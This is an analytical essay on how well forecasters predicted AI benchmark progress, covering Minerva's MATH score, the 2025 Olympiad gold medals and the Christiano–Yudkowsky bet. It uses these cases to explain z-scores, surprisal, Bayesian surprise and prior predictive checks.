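In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Contestants gave forecast distributions for the best AI scores on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH consists of about 12,000 school mathematics problems, many from competitions, and a system has to produce each answer rather than choose it from a list. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The other two benchmarks tested vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in video clips, and CIFAR-10 robust accuracy measures how well it classifies pictures altered to fool it.

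| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

When the contest opened, the best published score on MATH was 6.9%. The crowd expected 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt thought even these forecasts were bold, and wrote at the time that he wasn't sure the top of his own range would have included 50%. Steinhardt (2022) concluded in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that progress "ended up being much faster than predicted".

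The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built it. They started from PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that scored 8.8% on MATH. Further training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, with the formulas kept intact, raised the score to 33.6%. They then had the model write 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. This added almost 17 points, because the model's mistakes were spread over many different answers. Size alone doesn't explain the result, since the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, reached 25.4% with the same voting method, twice what the crowd had forecast.

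### One day's delay

Steinhardt recalled that the result appeared on the day the question resolved, but *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, 2023) dates the paper to 29 June, a day before the deadline.

If Google had published on 1 July instead, the answer for 2022 would presumably have been 6.9%, the best score that Lewkowycz and colleagues found in earlier work. The rules counted only results in a published paper or an official announcement. If the forecast was a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points (an assumption discussed below), the z-score would have been −1.2 instead of 7.5, and the crowd would have looked slightly too optimistic about AI. The result would have been about 1 bit less likely than the peak of the forecast, instead of 41 bits.

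A forecaster who read the paper on 1 July would have learned the same things about language models as one who read it on 30 June, so her Bayesian surprise about the pace of progress should be practically the same. The day matters so much here because the question asked for the score on a fixed date and progress came in one large jump. A question about when a system would reach 50% would have been far less sensitive to the exact day. Interpolating the crowd's forecasts puts that moment in about spring 2025, so it came roughly three years early on either date.

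The question also measured published results, which can differ from what systems could do. Lewkowycz and colleagues ran davinci-002, OpenAI's latest public language model at the time, and got 19.1%. If somebody had reported that score a month earlier, it would have been a moderately high result and nobody would have written about it.

### What the tails do to a z-score

The width of the crowd's 2022 forecast for MATH is available only as an image, so calculating a z-score requires an assumption about it. Cotra and Piper report that the forecasters thought a score above 20% "extremely unlikely". A normal distribution with a mean of 12.7% and a standard deviation of 5 points has a 90% interval from 4.5% to 20.9% and gives scores above 20% a probability of 7%. If anything, the forecasters' actual curve gave such scores less probability. With the assumed distribution, the result of 50.3% has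 a z-score of (50.3 − 12.7) ÷ 5, or about 7.5.

The probability of a result this far outside the interval depends almost entirely on the shape of the forecast curve. The table compares four shapes with nearly the same 90% interval. Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom is a bell-shaped curve whose tails shrink slowly. The last row shows a normal curve with 1% of the probability reserved for "something I haven't thought of" and spread evenly over scores from 0 to 100%. All the figures are calculated.

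| Shape of the forecast | Bits below the peak at 50.3% | Chance of 50.3% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40.8 | 1 in 37 trillion |
| Laplace | 15.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 10.6 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 99% normal, 1% spread evenly | 9.6 | 1 in 200 |

(If the 5 points serve as the scale parameter of Student's t, which makes its 90% interval wider, the figure is 8.6 bits.)

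All four forecasters would have published nearly the same interval, and none would have given a score of 50.3% a probability above half a percent. The z-score therefore establishes that the result was far outside what the crowd considered likely, and in which direction. It doesn't establish odds in the trillions, because those come from the extreme tail of a normal curve, and no one who enters a centre and a width into a website has considered whether the chance of a 40-point error is one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

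The percentage scale is also a problem because it stops at 0 and 100. The assumed normal curve gives impossible scores below zero the same probability as all scores above 25.4%. One standard remedy is to forecast the logarithm of the odds, ln[score ÷ (1 − score)], which has no upper or lower limit. A normal curve on that scale with the same 90% interval has a median score of 10%. The z-score of Minerva's result then falls from 7.5 to 4.2, and the chance of a score that high rises to about 1 in 73,000.

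The limits also restrict which z-scores are possible. With a mean of 12.7% and a standard deviation of 5 points, no result can have a z-score below −2.5, while a perfect score would have one of 17.5. The asymmetry reverses when scores get close to 100%. On the Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, the best score stood at 94.8% at the start of 2025. For a forecast centred there with the same standard deviation, even a perfect score would be only one standard deviation above the mean. Such small z-scores would not be evidence that AI progress had become predictable.

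### The forecasters or the tool?

Hypermind's website was partly to blame. On some questions it capped the standard deviation that contestants could enter, and it gave them no way to combine a narrow curve with a wide one. The prizes were also small. The 60 to 70 participants shared $5,000 per benchmark over four years, an average of about $20 each per question.

The best evidence comes from Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part and published his predictions. He had not reached the cap on the MATH question. He wrote afterwards that he would have given more weight to high scores with a more flexible tool, but he was 90% sure that the result, 50.3%, would still have been above his 95th percentile. He called his prediction "quite poor". He thought the cap mattered more for MMLU, and gave a 40% chance that the result would have been inside his 90% interval without the cap.

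A simple calculation supports him on MATH. To put 50.3% at the 95th percentile of a normal curve centred on 12.7%, a forecaster would need a standard deviation of about 23 points, and 29% of that curve would lie below zero. The contestants needed a lopsided curve with a long right tail rather than a wider normal curve, and few of them seem to have had one in mind.

Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, for a distribution of the best MATH score in 2026. The group used a tool that allows any shape and has no cap. Minerva's 50.3% lay at around the 75th percentile of its forecast, so Samotsvety had given about a one-in-four chance to a score at least that high *four years later*. Lifland belongs to Samotsvety, so this isn't a fully independent check, but low pay and a bad interface cannot explain why this forecast was so low.

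Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) attributes much of his error to neglecting base rates. Scores on new language benchmarks often rise very fast. On SuperGLUE, systems overtook humans within about a year and a half. The researcher Owain Evans pointed to LAMBADA, where scores went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction, almost the same rise as on MATH. Evans thought even a score of 80% on MATH should have had a probability above 5%, though he noted that he was saying so in hindsight. Lifland also thinks he underestimated how many easy improvements people would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models.

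Forecasters often give intervals that are too narrow, and one can sometimes detect this before the result is known. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was what percentage of the other participants the best off-the-shelf system would beat in a programming contest. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, plotted the answers and found them so narrow and scattered that at most half can contain the result, whatever it is. Well-calibrated intervals would contain it about 90% of the time, and readers were free to answer "0 to 100". Carlini reports the same overconfidence on all the questions. His respondents were readers who volunteered, so the exact share may not apply to professionals.

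If intervals labelled 90% contain the result only half the time, then under a normal curve the true standard deviation is 2.4 times the stated one. Applying this correction to the assumed MATH forecast raises the standard deviation to 12.2 points and lowers the z-score from 7.5 to 3.1. An understated standard deviation can therefore account for much of a very high z-score. But 3.1 is still high, so ordinary overconfidence would not fully explain the MATH result.

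### Surprise as a test of the model

So far the forecast has served as a yardstick for the result. Statisticians also use the result to test the forecast. In 1980 George Box proposed a check based on the forecast distribution that a prior and its likelihoods imply, which statisticians call the prior predictive distribution. With m(x) for the probability (or density) that the forecast gave to the actual result x, and X for an outcome drawn at random from the forecast, Box's tail probability is

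P[m(X) ≤ m(x)]

or in words, the total probability of all outcomes that were no more likely than the one that occurred. In the invented benchmark, a score in the 60–70% band has a tail probability of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, and a score in the top band has 0.05. For Minerva the figure is about 5 in 100 trillion under the normal curve and about 0.0017 under Student's t. Either would prompt a statistician to go back and examine the model.

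Metaculus shows the complement of this number for each forecast and confusingly calls it "surprisal". If a forecaster is well calibrated, the complement should fall between 95% and 100% about one time in twenty. Lifland found that his fell in that range more often, and concluded that the tails of his forecasts were, on average, too short.

Box's check needs no rival hypothesis, so it is useful when a forecaster has failed to think of the right one, but it can't show which part of the forecast was wrong. *Checking for prior-data conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) separates failures of a Bayesian forecast's two parts, the sampling model and the prior. If the sampling model, which gives the likelihoods, is wrong, then no hypothesis the forecaster considered fits the data well. If the sampling model is sound but the prior put most of its weight on hypotheses that the data make untenable, the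 forecast has what the paper calls a prior-data conflict. More data can fix a prior-data conflict, because the likelihoods eventually outweigh the prior, but a wrong sampling model has to be replaced.

Both diagnoses are possible for MATH. A forecaster might have believed that scores rise fairly steadily, most likely by 6 points a year. If growth was steady but much faster, she had a bad prior. If scores instead leap whenever somebody applies known techniques to a neglected benchmark, her sampling model was wrong, and assuming faster steady growth would have been a poor fix. One result isn't enough to tell which was wrong. Cotra and Piper lean towards leaps when they call progress on MATH "lumpy", and the way Lewkowycz and colleagues built Minerva fits that description.

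Evans and Moshonov test the prior alone by applying the check to a minimal sufficient statistic, a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the hypotheses and drops the rest. Evans and Jang (2011), in *A limit result for the prior predictive applied to checking for prior-data conflict*, argue that Box's original version is unsuitable for this purpose. For example, an observer who is nearly sure that a coin is close to fair might see ten heads in a row. That exact sequence is very slightly *more* probable than any mixed sequence, because the coin might be biased. Box's tail probability for the sequence is therefore 1, and the check finds no conflict. The relevant summary is the number of heads, which has a tail probability of about 0.002. (Both figures are calculated.) The problem doesn't arise with a single benchmark score, because the score is already its own summary.

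Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, build a check out of Bayesian surprise itself. They calculate the probability that a result drawn from the forecast would have changed beliefs at least as much as the actual one did:

P[Bayesian surprise of X ≥ Bayesian surprise of x]

(They allow a family of divergences that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence.) A small value means the forecaster changed her mind much more than she had expected to. They stress that the value calibrates the size of the change and does not measure evidence for or against a hypothesis.

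This calibration can reveal a problem with a forecaster's model that the number of bits alone would not. A forecaster who treats benchmark scores as mostly noise might use a gain of 0.1 in the normal model. Minerva's z-score of 7.5 then gives her 4.1 bits of Bayesian surprise, less than the 5 bits of surprisal from a coin landing heads five times in a row. But she had expected only 0.08 bits on average, and under her model a change as large as 4.1 bits should have been practically impossible. She should question the gain of 0.1 before relying on the small update it produces.

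By design, this check does not flag a result that all the hypotheses make equally improbable. "Steady" and "fast" gave the same low probability to a score of 4% on the invented benchmark, so that score leaves the forecaster's beliefs unchanged. The check of Nott and colleagues returns 1, while Box's returns about 0.001. A forecaster who runs both can tell that the problem is not her prior and may be something outside her hypotheses.

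### Was a large change of belief right?

After a failed check, a forecaster needs a rival hypothesis to decide what to believe instead. The cautious forecaster has one, because she reserved 1% for "something I haven't thought of" and spread it evenly over a hundred one-point bands. Under this assumed forecast, Minerva's score of 50% has a surprisal of 13.3 bits. Her belief in the vague alternative rises from 1% to practically 100%, so half of the surprisal, 6.6 bits, is Bayesian surprise. The other half remains because the alternative gave the band containing Minerva's score only a 1% probability, the same as every other band. Because it favors no score over another, the alternative is also of little use for forecasting 2023, though it was worth including in 2022.

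In July 2022, Steinhardt forecast the MATH score for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). His research group spent an hour listing what could raise the score. A better method than majority voting might add 8 points, and perhaps up to 25, since the medium-sized Minerva had produced at least one correct solution in 256 attempts on at least 68% of the problems. More mathematical training data might add 5 points, and better training of the underlying model 4. Steinhardt also extrapolated from past MATH scores, which had risen by 2.9 points a month since March 2021. That rate would have led to 85% by June 2023, but progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first leap, so he also calculated the score at 60% of that rate, which was 71%. He put the chance of no significant progress at 12%. After looking at the Metaculus crowd's forecast, he settled on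 a median of 73%, with 80% of his probability between 55% and 90%. His median for MMLU was 82%.

The results in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. They fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts, near the middle of what he had expected. Two good results prove little about a forecaster, and Steinhardt also had the last word on ambiguous resolutions, a double role he called "perhaps a bit sketchy". The research that produced the 69.6% on MATH included a version that scored about ten points higher, but it did not count because its training used data that the rules excluded. By interpolation, that score would have been at roughly his 68th percentile, still fairly close to the middle of his forecast.

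The 2021 crowd had expected 21% for June 2023. Steinhardt's new median was 52 points higher, although the surprise in 2022 was only 38 points, so the gain was above 1. Most of this update follows from the question, which asked for the best score so far. A record can't fall, so all of Minerva's 50.3% carried over to the next year, however lucky or untypical it was. What remained to be judged was how fast the score would rise after that. In 2021 the crowd had expected a rise of about 8 points between June 2022 and June 2023. Somebody who accepted the new record but kept the old pace would have forecast 59% and been 11 points too low. Steinhardt's median implied a rise of 23 points, and the actual rise was 19. In this case, a large change of belief about the pace was correct, even though a gain above 1 can look like an overreaction.

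Hypermind's contestants also updated, but less. In July 2022 their median for MATH in 2023 was 64.1%, and the final result fell within their range. They missed again on MMLU, where their median was 72.5% and the result was 86.4%, far outside their distribution. Steinhardt had said in advance that their figure was too low, based on a calculation anyone could have repeated. Minerva was much better at science and mathematics than Chinchilla, which held the MMLU record, and a system with the better of their two scores in each area would already have reached 74.2%. One participant later blamed less-informed contestants and the website, which displayed the current score and may have anchored people to it. The Metaculus crowd's forecast for MATH was slightly too high. Metaculus reported that the middle half of the crowd's distribution ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, and the result fell just below that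 range.

Another group had yet to react at all. In the first stage of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, around July 2022, superforecasters (people with outstanding records on general questions) had a 95th percentile of 55% for the best MATH score in 2024. Minerva had just reached 50.3%, with two years still to go. Steinhardt's explanation is that they had failed to predict Minerva, perhaps for lack of time, and they raised their forecasts in the later stage. (The tournament's resolved results come up again with the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad.)

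Minerva's implications for larger questions were much less clear. Lifland moved his median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. His median for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, moved only from about 2060 to about 2050, and he attributed only part of that change to MATH. The difference makes sense, since any account that predicts rapid progress on MATH also makes an Olympiad medal more likely, while many accounts of slow progress towards transformative AI are compatible with a good score on school mathematics. He warned against reading too much into a few results. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that the crowd expected more progress than occurred, and in Steinhardt's contest the score for robust image classification was below the forecast.

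Lifland arrived at these numbers by making "some intuitive adjustment based on 'surprisingness'", without a clear model of which abilities AI still lacked, and he called the method brittle. Surprisingness in this sense is surprisal. To work out how much to change his beliefs, he also needed likelihoods, which he didn't have, and he suspected that very few people had a model good enough to produce them.

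## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad gold medal: a large surprise with an update stated in advance

Lifland had to decide how far to change his views after seeing the MATH result, but the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano decided before the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) result. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022), Christiano described his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI. Christiano put the probability that an AI would perform at gold-medal level at one of the Olympiads up to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also listed the beliefs he would change if an AI succeeded.

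The IMO gives pre-university students six problems, each worth seven points, over two days. They have 4.5 hours each day to solve three problems. Contestants have to write proofs, and a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point. About 8% of contestants win gold.

In the same year, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants when an AI would first win gold. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 80 superforecasters and 89 experts could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022. The two groups' probabilities in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The last two columns are calculated, treating Christiano's and Yudkowsky's bounds as exact values.

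| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Surprisal (bits) | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.44 | 6.5 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 3.54 | 3.3 |
| Christiano | below 8% | 3.64 | 3.4 |
| Yudkowsky | above 16% | 2.64 | 2.3 |

We can calculate a z-score for a yes-or-no question by counting a gold medal as 1 and no medal as 0. If the forecast probability of a medal is p, the mean is p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and a medal has a z-score of √((1 − p) ÷ p). This z-score only restates the probability on a different scale. The superforecasters had given the medal a chance of about 1 in 43, which makes its z-score about 6.5, but under a normal distribution a z-score of 6.5 or more has a chance of roughly 1 in 25 billion.

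Christiano and Yudkowsky answered slightly different questions. Christiano required an AI built before the contest and working within its time limits, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano later wrote that he would have said 10% if an AI had until the end of 2025 to attempt that year's problems, which would have lowered his surprisal by about 0.3 bits.

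### The result and the bet

OpenAI announced on Saturday 19 July 2025 that an experimental language model had solved five of the Olympiad's six problems. It scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Two days later, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, announced the same score for a Google DeepMind model. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. Neither was generally available yet, but this doesn't affect the surprisals because the forecasts were about what an AI could do.

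IMO coordinators graded Google's solutions, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI had not arranged official grading. According to its announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and settled on the scores unanimously. Both models failed on Problem 6, a hard combinatorics problem (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), and OpenAI's model produced no solution.

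The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons between AI systems and the students, as *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports. He pointed out that a team that might not reliably win bronze could win gold if its leader gave it more time, rewrote the questions or submitted only the best of several attempts. A team could also withdraw quietly if it did badly. He declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods nobody had disclosed beforehand.

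Before the contest, Christiano had addressed several of these issues in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet. He would allow a system to write many candidate proofs as long as it chose which one to submit. A company could not run a hundred full attempts and report only the best one. He would give no partial credit, and he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

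The market was to resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. According to a comment under Christiano's original post, it resolved "yes" "with Paul confirming". Yudkowsky had won and so had nothing to concede, and it is unclear whether he ever formally accepted the settlement.

Unlike his first forecast, Christiano's second one held up. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. He counted Problem 6 as the hardest, or Problem 3 if Problem 6 was geometry or if Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics.

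That exception mattered in 2024, when Google's AlphaProof system solved a Problem 6 that almost no student had solved. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that this problem was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics. The rule therefore selected Problem 3, which AlphaProof had failed to solve. AlphaProof had also taken several days, so it would have missed the time limit anyway. In 2025 the rule selected Problem 6. For Christiano, the lack of a qualifying solution in any of the four years had a surprisal of only 0.06 bits.

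### How far Christiano planned to move

Christiano named two beliefs that a gold medal would change. The first was that transformative AI would arrive by 2040. The second was that there would be a "hard takeoff", in which AI would go from modest to overwhelming power abruptly instead of over years. The last two columns are calculated from his figures.

| Belief | Before | After a gold medal | Bayes factor | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
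|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 2.3 | 0.13 |

We can use Bayes' theorem to calculate the likelihoods these updates imply. If transformative AI was coming by 2040, the probability of a gold medal by 2025 was 0.40 × 0.08 ÷ 0.25, or 12.8%. If it wasn't, the probability was 0.60 × 0.08 ÷ 0.75, or 6.4%. So even if he had been certain that transformative AI was coming by 2040, he would have put the probability of no gold medal by 2025 at 87%. For this belief, 3.57 of his 3.64 bits of surprisal are remaining surprisal.

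The same likelihoods determine how he should have updated if no AI had won gold, the outcome he expected and had bet on. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 should then have fallen only slightly, from 25% to 23.7%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 28.3%.

He also explained why the medal would be weak evidence. The bet tested "a particular intuition" about theorem proving, a field he had never worked in. The field had hardly any trend to extrapolate, so a medal couldn't show that extrapolation fails. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so a sudden advance there would be compatible with smooth progress in more crowded fields. These are good reasons for a Bayes factor as low as 2, though the exact figure was a judgement.

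An update that is small in bits can still be important. Raising the probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% could alter a government's plans or a student's career choice, even though the divergence is less than a tenth of a bit.

Christiano should have made less than the full update, because he had written that his change would be "somewhat more limited" if an AI won gold in some years without being able to solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. If we assume he should have stopped at 35% for transformative AI and 40% for hard takeoff, the divergences are about 0.04 and 0.03 bits.

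He gave bronze or silver a probability of perhaps 20%, and said that neither would lead him to make any of these updates. A result in that range would therefore have had about 2.3 bits of surprisal for him but, by his plan, no Bayesian surprise about transformative AI. Google's system reached a silver-level score in 2024, although not within the time limit. His plan for silver wasn't quite consistent, because silver in one year makes gold in the next more likely, and he had already said that gold would change his view.

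### One bit of credit

Christiano promised Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit" for a gold medal. This bit is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between their forecasts, log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08). Unlike Bayesian surprise, it doesn't depend on an observer's prior.

Suppose an observer thinks that exactly one of the two forecasts is right and gives each a 50% chance. The table shows her calculation.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of gold | Surprisal under the hypothesis (bits) | Posterior |
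|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's forecast is right | 0.50 | 0.08 | 3.64 | 0.33 |
| Yudkowsky's forecast is right | 0.50 | 0.16 | 2.64 | 0.67 |

Her own forecast is the average of theirs, 12%, so the medal has a surprisal of 3.06 bits. The Bayesian surprise is

⅔ × log₂(0.667 ÷ 0.5) + ⅓ × log₂(0.333 ÷ 0.5) = 0.08 bits

and the remaining surprisal is

⅔ × 2.64 + ⅓ × 3.64 = 2.98 bits

The two add up to 3.06 bits, as the decomposition requires. Almost all the surprisal remains because both men had called the medal unlikely. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but even an observer who is now certain that it was right would have given the medal less than one chance in six. If the two forecasts had been 0.8% and 1.6%, the surprisal would have been 6.38 bits, more than twice as high, but the Bayesian surprise would still have been 0.08 bits.

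A third hypothesis changes the result considerably. One commenter on Christiano's post thought that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%, and another put the probability at 30%. Suppose the observer reserves a prior of 10% for the view that the medal has a probability of 60%, and splits the rest equally between Christiano and Yudkowsky. After the medal, she believes the third view with a probability of 36%. The surprisal is now 2.57 bits, of which 0.40 are Bayesian surprise, about five times as much as before. (The third view and its prior are invented.)

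Some readers objected that even one bit was too much credit. Christiano had suggested that someone who trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight after a medal, or Christiano 1.1 times the weight without one. A commenter proposed factors of 1.05 and 1.005 instead, because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Another pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of each man's thought, but readers wanted to know whose general account of AI was right. Christiano largely agreed, moved his suggestion to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

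The objection is sound, because someone with Christiano's general account of AI could have given the medal 15%, and someone with Yudkowsky's could have given it 10%. The likelihoods under the two accounts are therefore closer together than the two numbers in the bet. With a Bayes factor of 1.05 and equal priors, the Bayesian surprise is about 0.0004 bits.

Even taken at face value, bets like this one settle disagreements slowly. If Yudkowsky's probabilities are right, each such bet gains him an average of 0.05 bits of credit, because he usually loses an eighth of a bit and occasionally gains a whole one. At that rate, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in his favour would take nearly ninety independent bets of this kind. Christiano wrote that he would have liked more bets, but the two had struggled to find disagreements that would resolve in time.

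### An unusually easy Problem 3

Epoch AI had published its own forecast shortly before the contest and explained what each outcome would mean. It gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result, but expected to learn almost nothing from such a win, because AlphaProof is a specialised system that writes proofs in a formal language and could win gold with long case-by-case arguments. A gold or silver medal for a general language model would show that these models had improved at writing proofs. Epoch AI thought that only signs of creative problem-solving would be big news, since creativity might carry over to other fields.

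The forecast gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems. It gave only a 5% chance that a model would either show real creativity or solve Problem 3 or Problem 6, usually the two hardest. Both models then solved Problem 3, so the 5% event occurred, which has a surprisal of 4.3 bits.

Yet Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result provided little new information, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while Problem 6 was much harder than anything they had solved. It attributes this to bad luck in the choice of problems.

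The students' scores support this reading. More than 15% of them solved Problem 3, a higher share than in any of the previous ten years. A commenter on OpenAI's announcement estimated the chance of such an easy Problem 3 at 8%, and another noted that a publicly available Gemini model could sometimes solve it. If a language model could usually solve a problem this easy, luck with the exam would explain a 5% event without any new ability. The exam lacked problems of intermediate difficulty, so models with quite different abilities would all have scored 35.

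The result justified a larger update to the narrower belief about proof-writing. A few months earlier, the best publicly available language models could solve only two of the six problems on the 2025 American olympiad. Noam Brown of OpenAI described the IMO result as "a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI". *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* treats the method as the main news, because OpenAI credited general techniques, whereas Google's 2024 entry had been a specialised system. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that nobody had yet seen direct evidence of the new model's generality, which was a fair objection that week.

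Christiano, too, had expected a different kind of winner. His main worry in 2022 was that a more traditional theorem prover would win gold in a year with a low threshold, by solving the easier problems together with geometry and certain kinds of algebra. If only a quarter of his 8% was for a general language model (an invented share), the more detailed result would have had 5.6 bits of surprisal for him instead of 3.6. A forecaster who updates only on the gold medal ignores what kind of system won it, which may matter more for the future of AI than the medal does.

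### Surprise before the day itself

By July 2025 much of the surprise had already happened. The surprisal of an event under an early forecast p₀ can be split at any later forecast p₁ by the same person:

−log₂ p₀ = log₂(p₁ ÷ p₀) − log₂ p₁

The first term on the right is the surprisal that earlier news accounts for, and the second is the surprisal left for the day itself. For example, suppose someone started at Christiano's 8% and raised her forecast to 69% after Google's silver-level result in July 2024. At 8%, a gold medal in 2025 has a surprisal of 3.6 bits. Her 2024 update accounts for 3.1 of them, which leaves about half a bit for the day of the result.

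The 8% was Christiano's forecast, but the 69% was the price on Manifold after the 2024 result. To see how one forecaster's surprise is spread over time, we need a single source, and Manifold's prices can serve as one, at least roughly. We start from the 40% to which an early trader pushed the price in February 2022. We calculated the last two columns.

| Time | Price | Surprise used up since the previous row (bits) | Surprisal left in a gold medal (bits) |
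|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 40% | – | 1.32 |
| July 2024, after the silver-level result | 69% | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Earlier in 2025, at about its highest | 85% | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Just before the 2025 contest | 45% | −0.92 | 1.15 |
| Gold medal accepted | 100% | 1.15 | 0 |

The steps add up to the original 1.32 bits, but the fall from 85% to 45% is a negative step that cancels almost all the surprise from the earlier rise. The medal therefore surprised traders more in July 2025 than it would have a year earlier. The fall may be partly due to the rules, because Christiano had confirmed that only the 2025 contest still counted. The price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the remaining tenth of a bit or so reflects doubts about the grading and the bet.

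This record also helps in judging people who claimed not to be surprised. One commenter wrote that the headline result "was obviously going to happen" and was no update for anyone paying attention. Another pointed out that the market had been at about 40% just before. Most people who claim not to be surprised have no evidence for it, but the first commenter had bought "yes" shares earlier at about 20%.

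Forecasts of the date followed a similar pattern. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes median predictions for the first AI gold medal. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. It moved 14 years earlier in the twelve months that included Minerva's release, and only one year earlier when the medal came.

Anyone who planned to change other beliefs after a gold medal should have changed them gradually too. Christiano planned to put the probability of transformative AI by 2040 at 40% with a medal and 23.7% without one. Someone following this plan who thought a medal was 69% likely should already have been at 0.69 × 40% + 0.31 × 23.7%, or about 35%. The medal itself would then have added only five percentage points, with a Bayesian surprise of less than 0.01 bits. Someone who instead jumped from 25% to 40% on the day would have ignored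 the 2024 silver-level result for a year. These figures assume that the silver-level result matters for transformative AI only by making a gold medal more likely.

### The tournament's four AI questions

The Forecasting Research Institute also reports how well the two groups forecast results on three language benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. Models scored higher on all three than either group expected. The probabilities below are those each group gave the actual outcomes, and the other figures are calculated.

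| Question | Superforecasters | Surprisal (bits) | Domain experts | Surprisal (bits) | Bayes factor for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 3.43 | 21.4% | 2.22 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 3.80 | 25% | 2.00 | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 2.31 | 43.5% | 1.20 | 2.2 |
| IMO gold medal | 2.3% | 5.44 | 8.6% | 3.54 | 3.7 |
| Total | | 14.98 | | 8.96 | 65 |

The superforecasters' total is about 6 bits higher, a Bayes factor of about 65 in favor of the experts. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally would now assign a 98.5% probability to the experts' forecasts being the better guide.

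But adding the surprisals assumes that the four results were independent given each group's view, and they weren't. All four depended on how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2025. A superforecaster who learned in 2022 that MATH scores would rise sharply would have raised her forecasts for the other three questions too. At the opposite extreme, a gold medal would guarantee the three high benchmark scores. The joint probability of all four results would then equal the probability of the medal, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The total surprisals would fall to 5.4 and 3.5 bits, the Bayes factor to 3.7, and the belief in the experts' forecasts to 79%. The true values probably lie between these two cases, but we can't work out where from the groups' separate probabilities for each question.

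The four questions are also a selection from the 38, out of the tournament's 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. Those 38 covered subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy. Across all of them, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

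The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes a year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. So the evidence moderately supports the experts' view of AI progress, but it hardly supports the idea that experts forecast better in general.

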